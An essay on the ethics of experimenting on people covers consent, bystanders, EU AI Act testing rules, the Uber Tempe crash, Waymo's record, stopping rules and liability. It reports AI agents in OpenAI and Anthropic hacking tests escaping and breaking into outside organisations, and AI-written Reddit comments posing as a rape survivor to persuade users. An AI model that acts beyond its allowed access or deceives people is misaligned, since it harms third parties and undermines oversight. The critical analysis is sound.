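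These effects are tiny, but an average over hundreds of thousands of people could hide a larger effect on the few who were already depressed. Nobody asked the users about this experiment. When Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published it in 2014, they treated each user's earlier agreement to Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University decided that its review board did not need to examine the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had seen only the results. The journal later published an expression of concern. It accepted that a private company did not have to follow the Common Rule, but said the study may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

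Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022) write in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* that the Facebook study set off much of the ethical and legal criticism of experiments on platforms. The criticism did not close the gap in the rules, and a company might reasonably have concluded that the safest course was to keep running experiments and stop publishing the results. That would be a bad outcome, since outsiders could discuss the study only because its results were public.

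### AI-written comments on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich consulted an ethics committee before running an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. Users there post an opinion and invite others to change it. Over about four months in 2024 and 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them, which broke the forum's rules. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. In one version of the experiment, another model first guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. Its instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

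The researchers' draft reported that the AI-written comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it, so a person did approve each trial. But the people who received the comments had not consented, and someone who confided in a supposed fellow survivor could not know that they were talking to software.

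The ethics committee had warned that the study was exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The forum's moderators, who learned of the experiment only after it was over, say the researchers switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. After a public outcry in April 2025, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university said it would make its reviews stricter.

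### Studies designed by AI systems

An AI system that ran its own psychology experiment had much better safeguards than either of these. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025, first circulated as *Virtuous Machines*) describes a group of agents that formed hypotheses, worked out how many participants they needed and prepared a study on Prolific, a website that recruits paid volunteers. The 288 participants took tests of visual memory and mental rotation and answered a questionnaire about how vividly they could picture things. Humans had chosen these tasks in advance, partly to stay within the ethics approval.

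An Australian ethics committee, Bellberry, approved the work, and the website gave participants an information and consent form. The agents could have launched the study with a single command, but a person checked the settings and launched it. Two experimenters monitored participants' messages throughout. Each project cost about $4,500 for participants and $114 for computing. The agents' work was a very small part of the cost, so there was little financial reason to leave out the human check.

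After the first study, the system invented two more and reused the same participants' data, which had been collected before the new questions existed. This probably did no harm, because the system never had the participants' identities and the data were scores on memory tests. But it did affect the science, because the system had usable data from only 277 participants and had calculated that one of the later studies needed 566.

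In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) automated more of the process. Their system, Auto-Psych, studies questions such as which sequences of coin flips look random to people. It chooses the sequences that best distinguish between competing theories, builds a web page, recruits participants through Prolific, analyses their answers and designs the next experiment. It ran nine experiments on coin flips with 359 people and another nine on a language game with 1,659.

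All the experiments ran under one protocol that Stanford's review board had approved. The agents had to follow strict templates, and the software automatically added the consent form to each experiment. The protocol therefore covered a type of experiment, and the system filled in the details. This is sensible when participants face little risk, as with sequences of coin flips, but a mistake in a template can recur every time the system uses it. In the coin experiments, a template error caused questions to appear in order of how informative they were instead of randomly. A similar error that left out a warning about distressing images could have upset hundreds of people before anyone noticed.

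### Bystanders

Even where the Common Rule applies, its definition of a human subject leaves out anyone the researchers neither study nor record. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* notes that the federal regulations mention only minimising risks to research subjects, although a study that changes something in a participant's home can also endanger others who live there. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* describes a similar problem with wearable sensors, which can record people near the wearer. One participant worried that a GPS tracker could create legal trouble for undocumented immigrants travelling with its wearer. These companions have not consented, even if the wearer has, and a review board may not consider them.

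Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues wrote *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018) after serving on a panel about the Zika virus. Researchers had proposed deliberately infecting volunteers, who could then have passed the virus to other people. The Hastings Center reports that the panel thought such a trial could be justified in principle if it adequately protected both volunteers and bystanders. The panel advised against a trial at that time because it was unclear whether one would speed up a vaccine enough to justify the risk.

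The University of Washington's *Clinical trials' ethical liability* describes a proposal by Shah and her co-authors for funding agencies to identify two kinds of research: studies that pose a substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves, and studies with contentious risks and highly uncertain social value. A small group drawn from a national pool of ethicists, scientists, clinicians, policy experts and patient representatives would then review those studies. The first category would cover many trials in which an AI agent could reach outside systems, while the second would cover fewer. But an AI company that pays for its own tests has no funding agency to identify which ones need review.

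The Zika panel also held that risks to bystanders who have not consented must be close to zero. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* explains that researchers can achieve this by isolating participants while they are contagious, though this burdens participants considerably. The burden at least moves to people who have agreed to take part and can expect payment. Similarly, when an operator cuts off its test network from the internet, the operator bears the added expense and loss of realism instead of exposing strangers to harm.

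Steel (2026) argues in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* that bystanders cannot have a general right to refuse every risk. A driver slightly endangers each pedestrian, and someone who stays at home slightly increases the chance that the floor will collapse on the neighbour below. If the pedestrians and the neighbour could veto these risks, they could stop the same person from driving and from staying at home. Almost any clinical trial also affects outsiders slightly, even if only by making it harder to park near the clinic.

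A requirement for everyone's consent would indeed stop most research. If each resident independently has a 99% chance of agreeing, then:

Chance that all 100 residents agree = 0.99^100 ≈ 37%

Chance that all 1,000 residents agree = 0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.004%

Steel's argument works well for small risks of a kind that people already impose on one another, but it doesn't show that an operator may impose a large or unfamiliar risk without asking. An experimental car that is as safe as a careful driver adds little to the risk pedestrians already accept. If the car tries out unusual manoeuvres near them, it exposes them to a risk they have never accepted.

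### Police technology as an experiment

Some people become subjects of a trial because of where they live. Critics of police surveillance technology argue that when a department adopts an unproven tool, such as software that predicts where crimes will happen, it is experimenting on the people it polices. If the tool is wrong, residents may face more patrols and unjustified stops. Departments often test such tools in low-income communities of colour, with no clear hypothesis, little evaluation and no attempt to minimise harm. The critics add that the police would never test their own protective equipment this way.

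In 2011, *Time* magazine named the predictive policing program in Santa Cruz, California, one of the year's best inventions. In 2020, after residents had lived with the program for years, Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban the technology.

The police were not trying to learn much from this practice, and the lack of a proper test makes it harder to justify, because residents bore the risks of a trial without getting reliable knowledge from it. A city council can use the comparison with medical research to reject a tool that nobody has shown to work, even if the tool breaks no privacy law. Individual consent is of little help here, because nobody can opt out of a police patrol, and people planning a burglary would have the most reason to try. The community has to give permission before the trial begins and set a date by which the police must show results.

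### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

The European Union has written some of these ideas into law for a fairly narrow group of systems. Article 60 of the EU AI Act allows companies to test certain high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before they go on sale. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. The company must submit a plan to the national authority that sets out the test's objectives, methods, location, population, duration and monitoring. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. A test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. People must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, as explained in the discussion of irreversible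 harm.

Under Springlex's *Article 61* (2024), subjects must agree freely before they take part in a test, after receiving clear information about its nature, objectives and duration, and any inconvenience involved. They may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement when asking for consent would make the test impossible. The test must then have no negative effect on the subjects, and the police must delete their personal data afterwards.

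These protections are stronger than those Facebook's users had, but they would not have applied to the news feed experiment, because social media feeds are not on the list of high-risk uses. Article 60 also covers only tests done before a product goes on sale, so it does not regulate a system that keeps experimenting on customers afterwards. The Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test. A pedestrian near an experimental delivery robot would not obviously qualify, so the consent rules have much the same gap as the Common Rule.

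Article 60 of the EU AI Act, on real-world testing, originally applied only to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, the main alternative, testing in a "sandbox" under an authority's control, can be complex and challenging for companies. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which extended Article 60 to AI in certain regulated products, such as toys and lifts. A new provision, *Article 60a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in another group of products, including cars and aircraft, if they first adopt a framework for such tests. The extended rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

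The amendment gives more companies a legal way to test their products on the public. That could make testing safer if approved plans replace informal trials. But it also extends the rules to products that can physically injure people who never signed a consent form, so protecting bystanders matters more than it did before.

### Whether an escaped test is still research

The hacking tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations raise a different problem, because the companies never meant to test in the real world. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) also exempts systems that a company develops and uses only for scientific research.

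*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts the companies' tests beyond the Act's reach. The wording gives them a good argument, since the break-ins happened during tests. A test that attacks real companies is arguably taking place in real-world conditions, whatever its designers intended. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

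The Commission may have better arguments. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that Article 2(8) probably covers only what happens before any deployment, even to a company's own staff. On this reading, if OpenAI's employees were already using a model in their everyday work, a later test of that model might not be exempt. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, admits that this remains an open question. One difficulty is that the Act refers to a company's own use "in the Union", while much of the work at American companies happens elsewhere.

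Pistillo also notes that companies with the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The Commission could then treat a break-in as evidence that a company had assessed its risks badly, without showing that the test was a real-world trial. This seems the most promising route for a model that the company later sells, but it would be harder to use against a research model that never leaves the company.

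The inquiries are still at an early stage. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. They had handed over documents voluntarily, but Constantin adds that the European Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests to makers of advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October, the Commission's scientific panel on AI held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of models.

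*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, as of 6 December, a European Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. The Commission also wants to know whether the break-ins affected any organisations based in the EU. If it finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

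Whatever the Commission decides, the research exclusion does not give a company permission to enter someone else's computers. Article 2(8) requires excluded research to comply with other EU law. Permission to test a computer system has to come from whoever controls it, so a tester can authorise an attack on its own practice machine but not on someone else's machine on the same network. Hugging Face never gave permission.

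### Agreeing to trials that do not exist yet

Informed consent depends on someone being able to describe the experiment. When a system designs its trials as it runs, no description exists when the subject signs. On a strict view, nobody can consent to such a trial, because the subject can't be informed about it. The AI Act's definition of informed consent fits this view, since it refers to a person's willingness to take part in a particular test.

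People often agree to things without knowing the details. A patient may let a surgeon decide how to proceed after seeing what is wrong, and a volunteer in a psychology study rarely knows the questions beforehand. But they do know the range of what could happen. Someone who agrees to judge coin flips for Auto-Psych has a good idea of the worst that could happen, whichever sequences the software chooses. A Facebook user who accepted a data policy had no such idea, because Facebook did not say in the policy that it might try to change their mood.

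A person can give informed consent to a range of trials if the operator can describe the limits of that range. The description should include what the system may change, the worst plausible result, how many trials the person may face, what the system will record and when it will stop. If the system proposes something outside those limits, the operator has to ask again. If the operator cannot say what the worst result might be, consent to "whatever the system tries" is not informed.

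The Common Rule's broad consent option lets people agree in advance to future research on their identifiable data or biological samples, but not to new things that researchers may do to them. The second and third studies by Wehr and colleagues' system were closer to the permitted kind because they used old data to answer new questions. A system that keeps changing the prices or treatments people receive would need permission for much more than broad consent covers.

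Operators who say their systems run too fast to ask everyone for consent can usually slow the software down or ask people when they sign up. American rules do accept a similar argument in emergency medicine, where a patient may be unconscious and treatment cannot wait. Researchers must then consult the community beforehand, although Steel notes that they need only consider its views, not follow them. Emergency medicine is a weak comparison for most AI experiments because the people affected can usually answer if asked.

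### What happens to the experiment when people can refuse

A more serious objection is that letting people choose whether to take part can bias the results. Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter, using four features that users could switch off, such as personalised notifications. Each feature had already been tested in an experiment with a randomly chosen control group. They then compared users who had kept the feature with those who had switched it off, adjusting for differences between them but leaving out the control group. For three of the four features, this gave an effect in the wrong direction. People who switch off notifications differ from everyone else in ways that the data did not capture.

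This is a good reason not to rely on users' own choices as a replacement for random assignment. But it does not mean that an experiment has to be compulsory. Users in Milli and colleagues' experiments could also switch the features off, and the researchers could still calculate the effect on those who kept them:

Effect on people who kept the feature = average effect on everyone offered it ÷ share who kept it

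Suppose people offered a feature spend an average of 9 more minutes on the site than the control group, and 90% of them keep it. If those who switch it off behave as if they had never had it, the effect on those who keep it is 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10 minutes. Between 1% and 10% of users in the treatment groups opted out, so an off switch did little harm to the experiments. An operator that refuses to provide one should have to show why its case is different.

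An off switch protects only people who know about it. If Facebook had told its users that an experiment was running, what it changed and how to leave, they could have decided for themselves whether to take part, though knowing might also have altered how they reacted to their feeds. If secrecy is necessary, a review board can decide whether the question is important enough to justify it and require the researchers to explain everything afterwards.

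### Choosing whom to ask

The forms of permission protect people in different ways, and a risky trial may need more than one.

| Form | What speaks for it | Main weakness | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual consent | Each person can refuse for their own reasons | Slow, and does nothing for bystanders | Trials with a real risk to people the operator can identify |
| Broad consent | One request can cover many trials | People may not realise what they have accepted | Low-risk trials within a narrow range |
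| Community consent | Includes people who cannot opt out | A majority can accept a risk that falls on a minority | Streets, neighbourhoods and policing |
| Review by a board | Can compare risks and reject a bad trial | Members do not bear the risk themselves | Any trial with a real risk, alongside consent |

The case for individual consent is strongest when the risk falls on one identifiable person. People differ in what they fear and value, and they know this about themselves better than a board or a majority can. Consent is less useful when the risk is trivial and the requests are constant, because people soon stop reading them.

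Community consent is more controversial. Supporters argue that a community, like an individual, should be able to refuse to take part in research. Steel replies that a democratic community already exercises this right through its laws, so researchers who obey the law usually have its permission. He thinks consulting the community can still improve the research, but that the community does not need a veto. His argument is convincing for medical trials, which legislators have regulated in detail. It is less convincing for autonomous experiments, because a legislature that has never considered them has not really permitted them. If no law covers an experiment on a city's streets, the operator should ask the city council for permission and agree with it in advance on who will have the final say.

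It can also be hard to decide who belongs to the community. If a navigation service experiments with sending traffic down one road, the residents there may suffer while the rest of the city enjoys shorter journeys. A vote of the whole city would probably approve the experiment, so the residents' view should carry extra weight, or the operator should reduce their burden before asking everyone else.

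No form of consent can cover the organisations that an escaped agent might attack, because they have no shared government to consent on their behalf and do not know that a test is taking place. The operator therefore has to meet the near-zero standard that the Zika panel applied to bystanders, or not run the trial.

A review board can consider these people even though they cannot speak for themselves, but only if its rules require it to. Boards that follow the Common Rule may consider only subjects, and a board that the operator appoints and pays may be reluctant to refuse permission. The Zurich case suggests that the board's decision must also be binding, and that researchers must return to the board when they change the experiment. The operator of an autonomous system should build this second requirement into the software, so that a trial outside the approved range cannot start until the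 board has agreed to it.

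## Starting small, monitoring and stopping

Once an operator has permission for a trial, the usual advice is to start small, watch closely and widen the trial only if nothing goes wrong. Starting small limits how many people an early mistake can hurt. But a small trial without problems is only weak evidence that a larger one will be safe, because rare harms usually won't show up in it.

### How little a clean trial proves

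Suppose every trial carries the same independent chance p of causing harm. The chance that n trials cause none is:

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

To find the highest harm rate that is still compatible with a clean record, set this chance at 5%. Then np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so:

95% upper bound on the harm rate ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 harmless trials, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

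Anthropic's hacking tests had about one harmful run in 23,500. At that rate, a pilot of 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of producing no harmful runs.

For cars, the numbers are far larger. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, so with no deaths at all, the distance is:

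3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish that self-driving cars are safe before they go on sale. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years without a death to provide enough evidence. If one person died along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

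The calculation also assumes the later trials resemble the earlier ones. Strictly, the count should start again with each new version of the software, and a clean record on quiet streets is poor evidence of safety on busy ones.

### Widening in stages

The rule of three can help an operator choose the size of the next stage. After n harmless trials, nobody can rule out a harm rate of 3/n. At that rate, a next stage of m trials would cause this many harmful events on average:

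m × 3/n

An operator that has run 1,000 harmless trials and now runs 10,000 more is therefore risking about 30 harmful events. If it runs only another 1,000, it is risking about three. Doubling the total at each stage keeps that number at about three, however large the trial becomes. If three would be too many, the operator needs some reason besides the harmless pilot to believe that even doubling the total is safe.

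Stages can also differ in how much damage one mistake could do. An operator might begin at low speed, in daylight and with a person ready to take over, then relax these conditions one at a time. California's rules for driverless vehicles partly work this way. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer the vehicles for public use, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). Each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

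A phase of 50,000 miles is long enough to reveal common faults, but it is almost useless for estimating the risk of death. A car 100 times as deadly as the average human driver would still have about a 95% chance of completing the phase without killing anyone.

### A rule for stopping

A stopping rule is a condition, set before a trial begins, that ends the trial when met. Setting it beforehand matters because an operator with money and reputation at stake can usually find a reason to treat the latest injury as an exception. It also avoids the extra false alarms that come from checking the data repeatedly. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate is designed for one look at the data. Someone who looks ten times during the trial and stops at the first alarming result will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time.

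The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test in the 1940s that allows a check after every trial. It keeps a running score of how much better the results fit an unacceptable harm rate than an acceptable one. Suppose a rate of 0.1% is acceptable and 0.5% is not. The operator accepts a 5% chance of stopping an acceptable system and a 10% chance of widening an unacceptable one. Then:

Each harmful event adds ln(0.005 / 0.001) ≈ 1.61

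Each harmless trial adds ln(0.995 / 0.999) ≈ −0.004

Stop if the score reaches ln(0.90 / 0.05) ≈ 2.89

Widen if the score falls to ln(0.10 / 0.95) ≈ −2.25

With no harm at all, the score reaches −2.25 after about 560 trials. Each harmful event adds about 400 trials to that:

| Harmful events so far | Stop if they all came within | Otherwise widen after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | about 560 trials |
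| 1 | never | about 960 trials |
| 2 | the first 80 or so trials | about 1,370 trials |
| 3 | the first 490 or so trials | about 1,770 trials |

The two error rates divide the risk between the operator and everyone else. A mistaken stop mainly hurts the operator and its future users, while a mistaken expansion hurts the people the system then injures. With rates of 5% for mistaken stops and 10% for mistaken expansions, the operator is better protected. An approver acting for bystanders could swap the rates. The system would then need about 720 harmless trials before it could expand, and two harmful events within the first 240 or so trials would stop it.

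This test is suitable for minor harms, such as a failed delivery or a wrong price. It is unsuitable for irreversible harm because it would not stop the trial after one death. When a trial could kill someone, the operator should stop at the first death. Long before then, the operator should count near misses, which are common enough to be informative.

The test can also miss slow harm, because a fast system may complete 560 trials before any injury could appear. A trial should therefore count as harmless only after enough time has passed for harm to appear.

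### The Tempe crash

Uber expanded its trial in Tempe, Arizona, while removing safeguards. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's modified Volvo was driving itself round an 11.2-mile test loop at about 45 mph. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict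 that she was walking into the car's path.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second because Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. By then, a collision was unavoidable. Uber had programmed the car not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

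The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its systems working. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but physical tests by a British research centre also found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

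With those systems off, the last safeguard was the person in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez. Uber used to put two employees in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. In the autumn of 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages and that the show was playing on another phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

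Vasquez's inattention was serious but predictable. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people monitor automation poorly, especially when it rarely fails. She had completed the same loop 73 times. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings from the camera pointing at her, although Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in the previous eleven months. The company had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission to test, so no official had asked how it managed safety.

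Uber's cars had travelled the loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. By the rule of three, even if no one had died over that distance, the cars' death rate could still have been nearly 500 times that of human drivers.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs. Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car. Vasquez chose to watch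 television, but Uber's decisions affected how dangerous a lapse in her attention would be, and the court case did not examine those decisions.

Uber stopped all its public-road tests the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended them in the state a week later. When Uber resumed in Pittsburgh that December, it kept to a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, with two employees in each car and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, its revised software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. Uber could have made most of these changes before the crash. It already knew that people cross in the middle of the road, since it trained its operators to watch for them.

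### Driverless cars in 2026

The best evidence on driverless cars now comes from Waymo, which offers rides without a human driver. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way by the end of June 2026, up from 170.7 million six months earlier. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
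|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Three is a small number, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the figure for human drivers is right, the true reduction in serious crashes is probably at least 85%. Waymo publishes identification numbers for its crash reports, so outsiders can check the count. People who never chose to ride in the cars also benefit.

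The comparison has limits. Waymo did the analysis itself, and it raised the human figure for all injuries to account for crashes not reported to the police. The table groups deaths with serious injuries, so these figures leave Kalra and Paddock's question open, even though Waymo has nearly reached 275 million miles. The software has also changed over those miles.

The figures for human drivers leave out freeways, where Waymo had its worst trouble in 2026. In June it recalled almost 4,000 cars because some had driven into closed construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026) reports that this was the company's fourth safety recall in 28 months.

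The problem then came back on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt at the construction site, but it stopped freeway driving everywhere else too.

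Later that month Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person is directing traffic. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that the company knew of no collisions or injuries from these entries and was still working on a remedy. Officials were right to act on these near misses, because a road crew behind cones has no protection from a car that does not recognise the closure.

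Waymo's record is also not evidence about other companies' systems. In October 2026, a Tesla reportedly using its "Full Self-Driving" mode killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on a freeway in Vallejo, California (Barmann, 2026, *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*). That mode relies on customers to supervise the car with the same kind of attention that failed in Tempe, but without the three weeks of training that Vasquez had.

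### Have the trials repaid the public?

Waymo's trials on city streets have probably reduced injury crashes. The Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, has had about 128 fewer than it would have had if human drivers had covered the same distance.

That comparison assumes that each driverless mile replaced a human one, which is too generous. A background paper from the California State Assembly reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, of which only 32.3 million were with passengers. A human taxi also drives empty some of the time, but many of the empty miles may simply be extra traffic. Suppose, pessimistically, that only the miles with passengers replaced human driving, and that the same share applies everywhere:

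Injury crashes avoided = 0.525 × 1,024 − 183 ≈ 355

That is less than half of the 841 Waymo reports, but still a large gain. The result would be worse if some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or train.

These gains do not justify Uber's trial. Waymo produced them with different software and precautions, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that they depended on anything Uber learned in Tempe. They also cannot make up for Herzberg's death. The public can benefit overall even if some of the companies that experimented on it contributed nothing to that benefit, so a regulator who looks only at the total would have no reason to stop another careless company.

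### Who can stop the trial

The person best placed to observe a trial is often the least free to stop it. Vasquez could take the wheel, but she could not insist on a second operator. After the crash, Uber let any employee request a halt to testing. It also moved safety and training out of the operations department, so that the people judging the risk no longer reported to people who needed the cars to log test miles.

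Even an independent safety department still works for a company that wants to expand. Large medical trials often let an outside committee, which sees the results as they arrive, decide whether to continue. For driverless cars in California, the DMV makes the final decision. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that police have been able to issue notices since July 2026 when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and that a company can lose its licence for repeated or severe violations. The State Assembly's paper records that Cruise, another driverless car company, has lost both its permit to carry the public and its permit to test without a driver.

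The power to restart matters as much as the power to stop. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the November halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California was the second in 2026. After the first, the cars returned to the freeways and entered construction zones again. This time, the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. A stopping rule should therefore also state what evidence would end the stop, and someone other than the operator should decide whether the operator has produced it.

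None of this works unless somebody reports the harm. Federal rules require driverless-car companies to report crashes, including minor ones, and the Assembly's paper counts 927 reports in twelve months. The rules are useful for bystanders because the duty does not depend on a victim complaining. They still miss things:

- **Harm without contact.** If a driverless car makes another driver swerve into a wall, the company may have to report the crash, but Waymo leaves such cases out of its comparison because police data on human drivers leave them out too.
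- **Near misses.** A car that drives through a road crew's cones without hitting anyone has not crashed. Police notices can help here if an officer sees it.
- **Measures that companies can game.** California makes companies with safety drivers report how often the software hands over control. The NTSB notes the criticism that a company could lower this number by letting the software carry on in situations where it ought to give up.

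It can also be hard to decide which harms to count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a death in Dallas in which a car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. It is better to record such a death and argue about the cause afterwards than to let the operator decide which deaths are relevant.

Reporting is even weaker for software agents, because they leave no physical damage for the police to find. At least two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the intrusion. An operator that tests such agents should check its own records continuously, publish an address where outsiders can report suspicious activity, and authorize whoever answers those reports to stop the test.

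### The cost of stopping too soon

Stopping can also lead to deaths. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. If its figures are right and those miles replaced human driving, halting the whole service for six months would mean about 20 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Under the pessimistic assumption about empty miles, it would mean about 10. The victims would be hard to identify, and nobody would hold the regulator responsible for them, so a regulator may well be too quick to stop a system that is already safer than the alternative.

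The argument depends on having that evidence, which Uber did not have in 2018. An operator that can show only that its pilot has caused no harm so far does not have it either. The lives that a perfected system might save count against a pause only if the pause delays that system, and a preventable death can delay it longer. LAist reports that Herzberg's death forced other companies to slow their plans.

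There is often also an option between stopping entirely and continuing. California barred Waymo from freeways, where its cars kept entering closed lanes, but let them stay on city streets, where the figures are good. An operator can usually do the same by halting new trials while the service continues what it already does safely. Most of the 20 crashes then drop out of the calculation, and the drawback of pausing is that the next improvement comes later.

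## Paying for harm through liability, insurance and compensation

Even when a stopping rule prevents further harm, somebody still has to pay for the harm already done. At present, the victim usually pays first and then has to find a way to recover the money. Hugging Face, for example, investigated and cleaned up OpenAI's break-in itself before asking OpenAI for help.

### Who pays now

Injuries on the road are the easiest case, because courts have dealt with car crashes for a century. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter for an undisclosed sum less than two weeks after the Tempe crash. California requires any company that tests driverless cars to show that it can pay at least $5 million for injuries, deaths and property damage.

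Liability is much harder to establish when a software agent breaks into a computer. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that the main American hacking law requires proof that the attacker intentionally entered a computer without authorisation. The company running the test usually didn't intend a break-in, and nobody can sue or prosecute the agent. The same law lets victims sue for their losses but rules out claims over negligently designed software.

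The victim could sue for negligence instead, but many American courts reject such claims when the loss is purely financial, with no injury or damaged property. The cost of cleaning up after a hack may well count as purely financial.

Product liability is another possibility. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, points out that courts are unsure whether AI models count as products. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide, but the parties agreed to settle before trial. A model still being tested raises a further problem because nobody has sold it.

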